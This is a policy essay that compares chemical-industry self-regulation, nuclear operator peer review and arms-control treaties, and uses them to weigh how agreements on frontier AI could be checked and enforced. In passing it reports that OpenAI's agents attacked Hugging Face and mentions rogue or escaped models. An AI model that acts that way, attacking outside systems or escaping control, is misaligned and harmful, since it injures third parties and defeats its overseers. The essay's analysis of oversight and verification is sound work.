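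Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products, and emergency planning with neighbours. They described what a company should do but required no specific results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form.

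The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had not expelled any. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason was antitrust law, which often limits such penalties. In addition, the board was made up of executives from member companies, and it had little independent evidence against any of them because the companies graded themselves. Even after expulsion, a company would still have made chemicals, and its next accident would still have hurt the other companies' reputations.

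Expulsion is also too severe a penalty for a small failure, such as training staff a year late. If the association has no smaller penalty, it will probably do nothing about such failures. Outsiders have sometimes called for expulsion, as when 21 American state legislators asked the association to expel three makers of flame retardants for unethical behaviour (SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms*).

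### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox could test the code because American law has required factories to report their toxic releases since 1987, whether or not they belong to Responsible Care. Their sample covered 1987 to 1996 and included 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

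The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then worked out how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year, and compared each plant's emissions with that figure. This kept them from calling a company dirty just because it was large or made a product that always causes a lot of pollution.

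Companies that polluted more than others in the same branch were more likely to be members. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, but that comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The data therefore give no evidence that the code helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

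The whole industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50% over the period, but this doesn't show that the code improved members' performance. Members' rate of improvement was about the same after 1990 as before, while non-members' rate rose. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Neither of the studies that scored the AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 compared signatories with non-signatories in this way.

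King and Lenox's result has two weak points. Members may have measured their emissions more carefully than other companies and so looked dirtier than they were, and they may have run out of cheap improvements sooner. But a later study of the same early period, which Vidovic and colleagues cite, also found that membership made pollution worse, so it seems unlikely that the code greatly reduced it.

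The code's record on accidents looks better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. To separate the code's effect from the kind of company that joined, they used differences in pollution regulation, which made some companies more likely to join but should not have affected accidents directly. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

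This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A company therefore has a good reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. AI companies share warnings about jailbreaks for much the same reason.

The code also helped the companies. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after Bhopal, and less after Responsible Care began. Members therefore protected their reputations somewhat without reducing pollution any faster. King and Lenox call such a code a potential "smoke screen", because careful and careless companies look alike once they all belong to it. The same could happen with the White House accord if all six companies have auditors whose findings stay private.

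### What outside certification changed

The association later tried to fix the lack of outside checks. In 1996 it introduced a voluntary review by other companies, which did not cover emissions. From 2005 it required members to get independent certification. Accredited auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants by the end of 2007, and members had to renew their certificates every three years.

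Vidovic and colleagues tested whether certification reduced pollution by comparing the change in emissions at members' plants with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. If both groups cut their emissions by 20%, for example, the estimated effect of certification would be zero. In the final version of their study, published in 2019 and covering 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically detectable effect on emissions.

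Certification had no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents either, according to *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), which compared members and non-members among 1,136 plants over the same period. This does not contradict Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, who studied whether membership helped before 2001, because Li and colleagues studied whether adding auditors helped any further.

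The most likely reason for these results is what the auditors checked. A company got its certificate by showing that it had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals and was making progress. It did not have to meet any particular level of emissions. The audits in the White House accord have the same weakness, because they hold a company only to its own intentions.

Another possible reason is that regulation had left less for an auditor to add. By 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, so members and non-members had to do many of the same things. The studies therefore don't show that outside checks are useless in general. Andrew King later wrote that effective industry programmes tend to combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of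 Industry Self-Regulation*). By the time Responsible Care added such checks, the government had already introduced much of the threatened regulation.

### How the weapons treaty reaches a private plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it. Members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

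Companies are not parties to the treaty, so it applies to them through their governments. Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to back this with criminal law. The ban must also cover the state's citizens abroad. A chemicals executive who sold nerve gas would therefore face prosecution at home, even if the company had never promised anything. Antitrust law does not prevent companies from complying, since they are only obeying a law.

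Each state must also tell the OPCW every year which plants on its territory make certain chemicals. To do this, it needs a law that requires companies to report to it. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) sets out the categories, and the table adds an example of each.

| Category | Example | When the state must declare a plant |
|---|---|---|
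| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Above 100 grams a year |
| Schedule 2: a significant risk, but made in modest amounts for peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Above an amount set for each chemical |
| Schedule 3: made in large amounts for peaceful uses | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | Above 30 tonnes a year |
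| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

Inspectors then visit plants to check these declarations. They watch Schedule 1 plants most closely and visit only a small selection of those in the last category. Bertha thinks they should visit more of that category, because small, flexible plants are easier to convert to making weapons. By early 2013 the OPCW had carried out 5,076 inspections in 86 countries, nearly half at industrial sites and the rest at sites connected with weapons. It had about 100 inspectors in 2021. Members have agreed on 241 industry inspections for 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*.

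These visits are routine, so they do not imply that anyone suspects the company. Inspectors also check claims about physical facts, such as which chemicals a plant makes and in what amounts, whereas Responsible Care's auditors mostly examined how a company managed itself.

The lists determine what inspectors look at, but they do not limit the ban. Under the treaty, any toxic chemical is a weapon if somebody intends to use it as one. The Novichok nerve agents, for instance, were illegal as weapons long before members added them to Schedule 1, which happened only after an attacker used one in Britain in 2018. States did not have to declare them until the change took effect in 2020. California's main AI safety duties depend on a threshold of computing power, so a developer that finds a way to build a dangerous model with less could escape them. An AI law could instead follow the treaty by using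 the threshold only to decide whom to inspect and banning the dangerous conduct for everyone. An outdated threshold would then do less damage.

The treaty also gives companies a reason to want their country to join, because members restrict exports of Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside it. Responsible Care gave companies no similar reason to join, since a company outside the association could still sell to the same customers.

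The treaty has been most successful at destroying governments' own weapons. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, according to India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC. The United States and Russia both missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012, but neither suffered any penalty. Both had reported their delays openly and kept destroying weapons under inspection, so other members had little reason to treat them as cheats.

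### The inspection that nobody requests

If a state suspects another of cheating, it can ask for a challenge inspection. Inspectors can then go anywhere in the accused country at short notice, including places it has never declared. The accused state cannot refuse. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, and to do so three-quarters of its 41 members (at least 31) must vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

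The right to request a challenge inspection is a stronger power than anything AI companies have offered each other, but no state used it in the treaty's first 24 years. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but never requested an inspection there. In 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria after a chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

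Bertha attributes the reluctance partly to the fact that no state has yet requested a challenge inspection. The longer this continues, the more attention the first inspection will attract, and the worse it will look if the inspectors find nothing conclusive. A guilty state could then claim that the OPCW had cleared it. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the cheating, and it can expect the accused state to demand an inspection in return. The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives states a milder option. They can ask the Executive Council to clarify a doubt and, if still not satisfied after 60 days, request a special meeting of all the members.

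AI companies would probably be just as slow to accuse each other. If Google asked for an emergency inspection of Meta and the inspectors found nothing, Google would look as if it had tried to disrupt a competitor, and Meta might sue. An embedded evaluator avoids this problem because it can start checking without anyone making an accusation. An agreement between companies should therefore rely mainly on routine access and keep surprise inspections as a backup that the companies may never use.

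### A proven breach: Syria

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013 under Western pressure, after being accused of attacking its own people with poison gas. It declared a stockpile, and inspectors verified its destruction, but the declaration was false. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) describes how Bashar al-Assad's government kept trying to hide the size of its programme, and how OPCW staff kept reporting that the declaration was incomplete.

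Syria also went on using the weapons. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the members suspended Syria's voting rights and some other privileges, which they had never done to a member before.

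Losing its voting rights in The Hague mattered little to a government fighting for its survival, and Syria did not reveal its hidden weapons in response. The fall of Assad in December 2024 let the inspectors in. By March 2026 they had settled only 7 of the 26 open questions about Syria's declarations, and more than 100 sites awaited a visit or a decision, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). In May they announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026), and Syria destroyed 42 of the munitions in August (Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*).

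The inspectors had noticed the breach years earlier, so the treaty's weakness in this case was enforcement. The OPCW's staff cannot even open an investigation on their own initiative. After reports of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, for example, the OPCW had to wait for a member state to make a well-supported request.

Evidence can disappear during a delay even when a government is cooperating. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors could not visit until January 2026 because the area was unsafe. By then the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said they had been taken to a scrapyard the month before. An AI company can delete records of a training run much faster than it takes to scrap 75 cylinders, so an evaluator who has to wait five months for access may find very little.

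Like the chemical association, the treaty's members did not expel the offender. In their case the treaty forbids it, with good reason, since a state outside the treaty would have no duties under it. Syria lost its vote but kept its obligations, which passed to the new government when Assad fell. That government has since given the OPCW more than 50,000 pages of documents. An industry body could copy this rule by suspending a careless member's vote while still requiring it to report and admit inspectors. But the member could resign, and it is much easier for a chemical or AI company to leave an industry body than for a state to leave a treaty.

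### Why nuclear operators policed each other better

America's nuclear power companies built a stronger industry body than the chemical companies did. The nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. INPO's first chairman said the companies had realised that an accident at any plant would affect them all, and he called each company "a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King).

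INPO sends a team to every American nuclear plant about once every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other power companies, who know how a well-run plant works and what people at a badly run one try to hide. They read the procedures and watch operators at work, and INPO then grades the plant. At an annual meeting, chief executives see how their plants compare with the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade costs money even if nothing has gone wrong.

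The power to shut down plants belongs not to INPO but to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that the political scientist Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, who cite Rees's work, report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Commission, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Chemical Weapons Convention |
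|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | The company itself, and outside auditors since 2005 | Teams that include staff from other operators | International inspectors |
| **What they check** | Mostly management systems | How well the plant is run | Which chemicals a plant makes, and how much |
| **Smallest penalty** | Embarrassment in front of other members | A higher insurance premium | For a company, whatever its national law provides |
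| **Largest penalty** | Expulsion | A shutdown order from the regulator | For a company, criminal conviction; for a state, loss of rights or action by the UN Security Council |

Much of INPO's advantage comes from the penalties. An insurer can raise a premium in proportion to the problem, whereas expulsion is all or nothing. And because an insurer and a regulator impose the penalties, the power companies do not have to punish a competitor themselves, which makes it easier for them to be frank and reduces their antitrust risk.

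Some of the nuclear operators' advantage came from their industry. There were fewer of them than chemical companies, and regulation limited how much they competed with each other. A power company in Ohio could show its methods to one in Georgia without losing customers. The operators also had more to fear from each other's mistakes, because as of 2008 American regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident.

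The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, but every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

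Like INPO's members, the leading AI companies are few and, since the Hugging Face attack, have had reason to fear each other's accidents. But they compete fiercely, and OpenAI staff who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars, so independent evaluators would have to replace the visiting peers. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would also need someone to punish a company that scored badly. It could pass its findings to New York's new AI office or the European Commission, much as INPO did with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but only if the companies dropped their plan to keep government out.

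## Treaties between rival states, on weapons and on AI

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, yet they agreed to let each other's inspectors live beside their missile factories. Enemies can therefore make detailed agreements and check that the other side keeps them, though they seldom do. No two states have agreed to anything as intrusive on AI.

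### Nuclear treaties with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Each side first told the other how many missiles it had and where it kept them, and inspectors visited the sites to check. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Up to 30 American inspectors also lived at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled missiles, and Soviet inspectors lived near a factory in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray containers leaving the plant to check which missile was inside.

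New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The two countries exchanged data on their forces twice a year, notified each other when they moved or changed weapons, and could each carry out 18 inspections a year. By February 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 notifications and made 328 inspections. An inspector could pick a missile and count its warheads, but the host country could cover them first to hide their design.

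The nearest equivalent among AI companies to the inspectors at Votkinsk is the embedded evaluator. The inspectors worked for the rival state and reported to it, whereas an evaluator works for neither company, and a rival company learns only what the evaluator is allowed to publish.

### A weapons treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

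The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it in a network of apparently civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the laboratories, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

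Even inspectors might not have caught the Soviet Union. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so finding one doesn't prove a breach the way finding a banned missile does. Members of the convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Daley also blames the collapse on disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

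### How the nuclear treaties ended

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. The right to inspect had expired in 2001, so the United States relied on its own intelligence, which it was reluctant to publish in full. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations in turn. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving, and the treaty ended that August.

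New START stayed in force until it reached its time limit in February 2026. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two countries had already used, and they had no successor ready when it expired.

Both treaties also had an exit clause. A state could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and no court could overrule that decision. It had to give six months' notice under the INF Treaty, or three under New START. Few governments would sign a treaty on their most important weapons if they could never leave it, and the notice period gives the other side time to respond. AI companies' own policies lack this protection. Anthropic, for example, had no duty to warn its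 rivals before it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

How much notice a state should have to give before leaving a treaty depends on how fast it could then build what the treaty restricted. Building a new fleet of missiles takes years, so six months is a useful warning. But a state that already has the chips could train a much stronger AI model within months of leaving. An AI treaty would therefore need a longer notice period than New START had, and inspections would have to continue throughout that period.

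### Do states check the most dangerous weapons most closely?

States often promise to limit weapons without arranging any checks. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how much oversight they had. Nearly 40% had none. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Like many of these treaties, the White House commitments of 2023 had no checks.

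A second team at Uppsala University in Sweden asked whether more dangerous weapons get stricter checks. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- how many methods of checking they provide
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover
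- whether the inspectors are independent
- whether the agreement provides for satellites and similar national means of monitoring

The number of methods and the depth of access had the highest weights, at 2.0 each. Automatic inspections and the stages covered had a weight of 1.5, and the last two features had lower weights.

| Agreement | Score | Who could inspect whom |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 58.69 | The two superpowers, each other |
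| New START | 56.84 | The United States and Russia, each other |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | The two superpowers, each other |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.82 | An international agency, Iran only |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | Members, each other, from the air |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Nobody |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | Members, each other's bases |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | Members could observe each other's activities |

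Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than the others, but there were many exceptions. Biological weapons could kill millions of people, yet their treaty scored about half as much as the Open Skies treaty, which only lets members photograph each other's territory from aircraft. Wan, Miars and colleagues conclude that political symmetry explains the strongest treaties better than danger does. The Americans and the Soviets had equal reason to demand strict checks and equal power to insist on them.

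The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is thin. The researchers did the work at a two-day event and did not score symmetry, so they could not compare it with danger as an explanation. The three highest-scoring treaties are all nuclear weapons agreements between the same two countries, which makes symmetry and danger hard to separate. The Iran deal, which scored fourth, is a counterexample because it was very lopsided. Some of the scoring also looks doubtful. The Antarctic Treaty gives members' observers access to every base at any time, but it scores below a treaty with no inspectors.

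If the conclusion is right, a strict AI treaty will be easier to reach when the United States and China are roughly level than when one is well ahead. The same would apply to companies. Anthropic and OpenAI could each demand equal access, while a small developer would probably have to accept their terms.

### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered another explanation for why arms control is so rare. Each state needs to see enough of the other's activities to know that it is not cheating, but what inspectors see can also help a rival win a war. In the 1990s, for example, UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, and the United States reportedly used some of what they learned to choose targets when it bombed the country in 1998. A government that fears this may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing illegal to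 hide.

This can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each state will sign only if it has at least a 60% chance of catching the other cheating and the inspectors' visits reveal no more than 3 points' worth of its secrets.

| What inspectors visit | Chance of catching a cheat | Secrets lost | Will the states sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | 80% | 1 point | Yes |
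| A mixed factory, on a short tour | 30% | 2 points | No, they would learn too little |
| A mixed factory, with full access | 80% | 6 points | No, they would reveal too much |

If a factory does legal and illegal work in the same building, inspectors on a short tour miss the illegal work, but a search thorough enough to find it also reveals secrets about the legal work.

Daley points out that a large data centre is easy to find, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power and cooling. In this it resembles a missile silo. But it is also like a factory that makes both civilian and military goods, in that what happens inside is harder to judge. The same chips may train a commercial model in the morning and analyse intelligence in the afternoon. To check whether a training run stayed under a limit, inspectors may need to see how many chips there are, how they connect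 and what they are computing. From this they could also work out how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis, and where its bottlenecks are.

Coe and Vaynman's problem is therefore most serious for limits on training that a state could do in secret. It hardly affects promises about models already on sale, which a rival can test as a customer, or incident hotlines, where the sender chooses what to reveal. If one side expects to win the race and dominate the other, secrecy is not the main obstacle, because that side would not want the limit even if checking were perfect and cost nothing.

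Better technology can reduce the problem, but Daley warns that it can also make it worse. An AI system that can spot an illegal training run in a set of records could also extract secrets from them, and a rival could store the records until it had a stronger system. The inspected state may respond by releasing less, which makes its compliance harder to judge. Opponents of the treaty at home can use that doubt to demand more access, making the inspected state even more nervous.

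How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The two countries failed to agree. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes, and both countries continued them.

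The problem is milder between two American AI companies. If an evaluator leaks OpenAI's secrets to Anthropic, OpenAI may lose billions of dollars, but it can sue and doesn't risk a military attack. Companies that refuse checks the superpowers accepted on their nuclear missiles should have to explain why their secrets need more protection than the missiles did.

### What states have agreed about AI

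The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 had the widest support among the major AI powers. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed it, along with the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. They said they would cooperate on understanding the risks, but each would make its own policy. The declaration is not a treaty and sets no limits on what states may do.

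The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 members, but other states can join the convention, and the United States signed it under President Biden. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

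Members of the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the exceptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.
- Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
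- States must address the risks from private companies, but they can choose their own measures instead of applying the convention's duties to them.

Members of the convention report to each other on what they have done, and no inspectors check the reports. A country could ratify it and place almost no new duty on OpenAI or Anthropic. California's SB 53 has a narrower subject and covers only one US state, but it specifies these companies' duties much more precisely.

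### The incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, had trouble starting to talk. The Americans sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

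Events in the summer of 2026 gave the US and Chinese governments a more practical reason to talk. On 20 September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, either country could use it to warn the other about a rogue AI anywhere in the world, or to explain that one of its own autonomous systems had done something that looked like an attack.

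Trump and Xi approved the idea at their Washington summit later that week. The White House announced it in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, planned the next exchange for November, and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to the passage reproduced in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed this, but neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

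Even the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement names the kinds of information that companies should share. An American–Soviet agreement of 1971 was also more exact, requiring each side to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. Without a definition of what must be reported, China could say nothing about an escaped model and still claim to have kept its word. The channel could be valuable anyway, because a country whose AI has attacked somebody by accident urgently needs to explain itself. But it would work only if both sides answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

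Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that they would make "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

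Bessent described one guardrail in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first promise is broader, because it also covers the thousands of small decisions an army makes each day. No written statement from the talks contains either version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

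The promise would be hard to check even if it were written down, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the limits were clear.

### Two draft treaties

Researchers have drafted much stronger agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that nobody be allowed to build AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until it is safe, which could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks such a system would probably kill everyone. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let development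 continue unless tests show that a model is too dangerous.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The amount of computing used in training | A government institute finds that a model above a computing threshold poses unacceptable risk |
| **Limit** | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²²; no research that leads towards superintelligence | The state must make sure the model's developer pauses |
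| **Verification** | Tracking of chips, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Tests during development, audits of security and management, reports from cloud companies, tracking of chips and inspections |
| **Response to a breach** | Diplomatic pressure, then economic sanctions, then other ways of disrupting the work | Each state enforces the treaty at home |

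The MIRI limit is strict. The main duties in California's law begin at 10²⁶ training operations, a hundred times higher, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much training compute as the draft would allow. Companies could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

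The ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues don't like it either, but they estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. After four years, a legal training run could produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much computing at the start. Eventually, ordinary computers would be enough, and nobody could monitor them all. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so a government could keep track of them. But that would mean watching scientists who had done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues reply that leaving superintelligence to a handful of company leaders would concentrate power even more.

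*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, gives more detail about the institutions. It would create an agency with a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Countries would have 120 days to move their large groups of chips into declared sites. A majority of the council would have to approve each challenge inspection, which would make these inspections even harder to start than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention requires a vote only to stop a challenge inspection, and states have still been reluctant to request one.

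The MIRI plan may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote it to stop development before any AI could automate AI research. They warned that once merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, limits on training would not be enough, and governments would need more invasive controls on how people use existing models. AI now speeds up research at the leading companies, and OpenAI's agents have already attacked an outside company. A treaty drafted today would probably have to cover the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

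Scholefield and colleagues ask for less, so states might find their treaty easier to accept. It would cover civilian and military models, and the United States and China would both have to join. But it relies on tests that cannot yet certify a model as safe, as Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged. The testers would also have a conflict of interest, because for security reasons an institute may be able to examine closely only the models developed in its own country. An American institute would then decide whether OpenAI had to pause, and China would have to trust its decision. Scholefield and colleagues think an international inspection team would reduce suspicion, but that would bring back the problem of secrets.

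There is also no agreed starting threshold. The proposals reviewed set the first limit anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range.

### Starting with something smaller

In his September essay on pacing, Dario Amodei described four possible international agreements, ranging from narrow bans to a full pause. They would differ greatly in how much states had to reveal. For example, a ban between two countries on using AI to develop biological weapons would protect both without requiring either to describe its best model. A full pause would require each to know what every large data centre in the other was doing.

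Daley examines an arrangement that falls between these extremes. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, but neither would have to slow down. Each would get some warning of what the other was building, which would make the race less frightening, though only if the warning came before the model was finished.

Starting small also gives rivals practice at cooperating, and Askell and colleagues' case for small steps applies to states as well as companies. Scher and colleagues describe a version of their plan that starts with transparency and builds from there. States may, however, take only the easy steps. The 1963 test ban made the air cleaner but did not stop the superpowers from developing new warheads.

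### The case against a treaty

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no binding limits. They doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" AI means, since people within a single country already disagree. They also argue that a limit on AI could restrict free speech, and that checking compliance would require access to models, data and code that no government would grant. Above all, they expect authoritarian states to cheat and catch up while others comply.

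The first objection is strong against treaties that set out broad principles, such as the Council of Europe's. It is weaker against a limit on computing, because Americans and Chinese can count operations the same way even if they disagree about values. The objection about access is more serious, and Coe and Vaynman's argument supports it. But governments have sometimes granted access that seemed unthinkable a few years earlier, as the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk.

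The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no verification system, on an enormous scale. But it also destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched, and the United States accused Russia of breaking that treaty only after the inspections had ended. This record is a good reason to reject treaties without verification, but not to reject all treaties. A verified limit on AI would also stop China from using the period of the limit to catch up, because China would have to obey it too.

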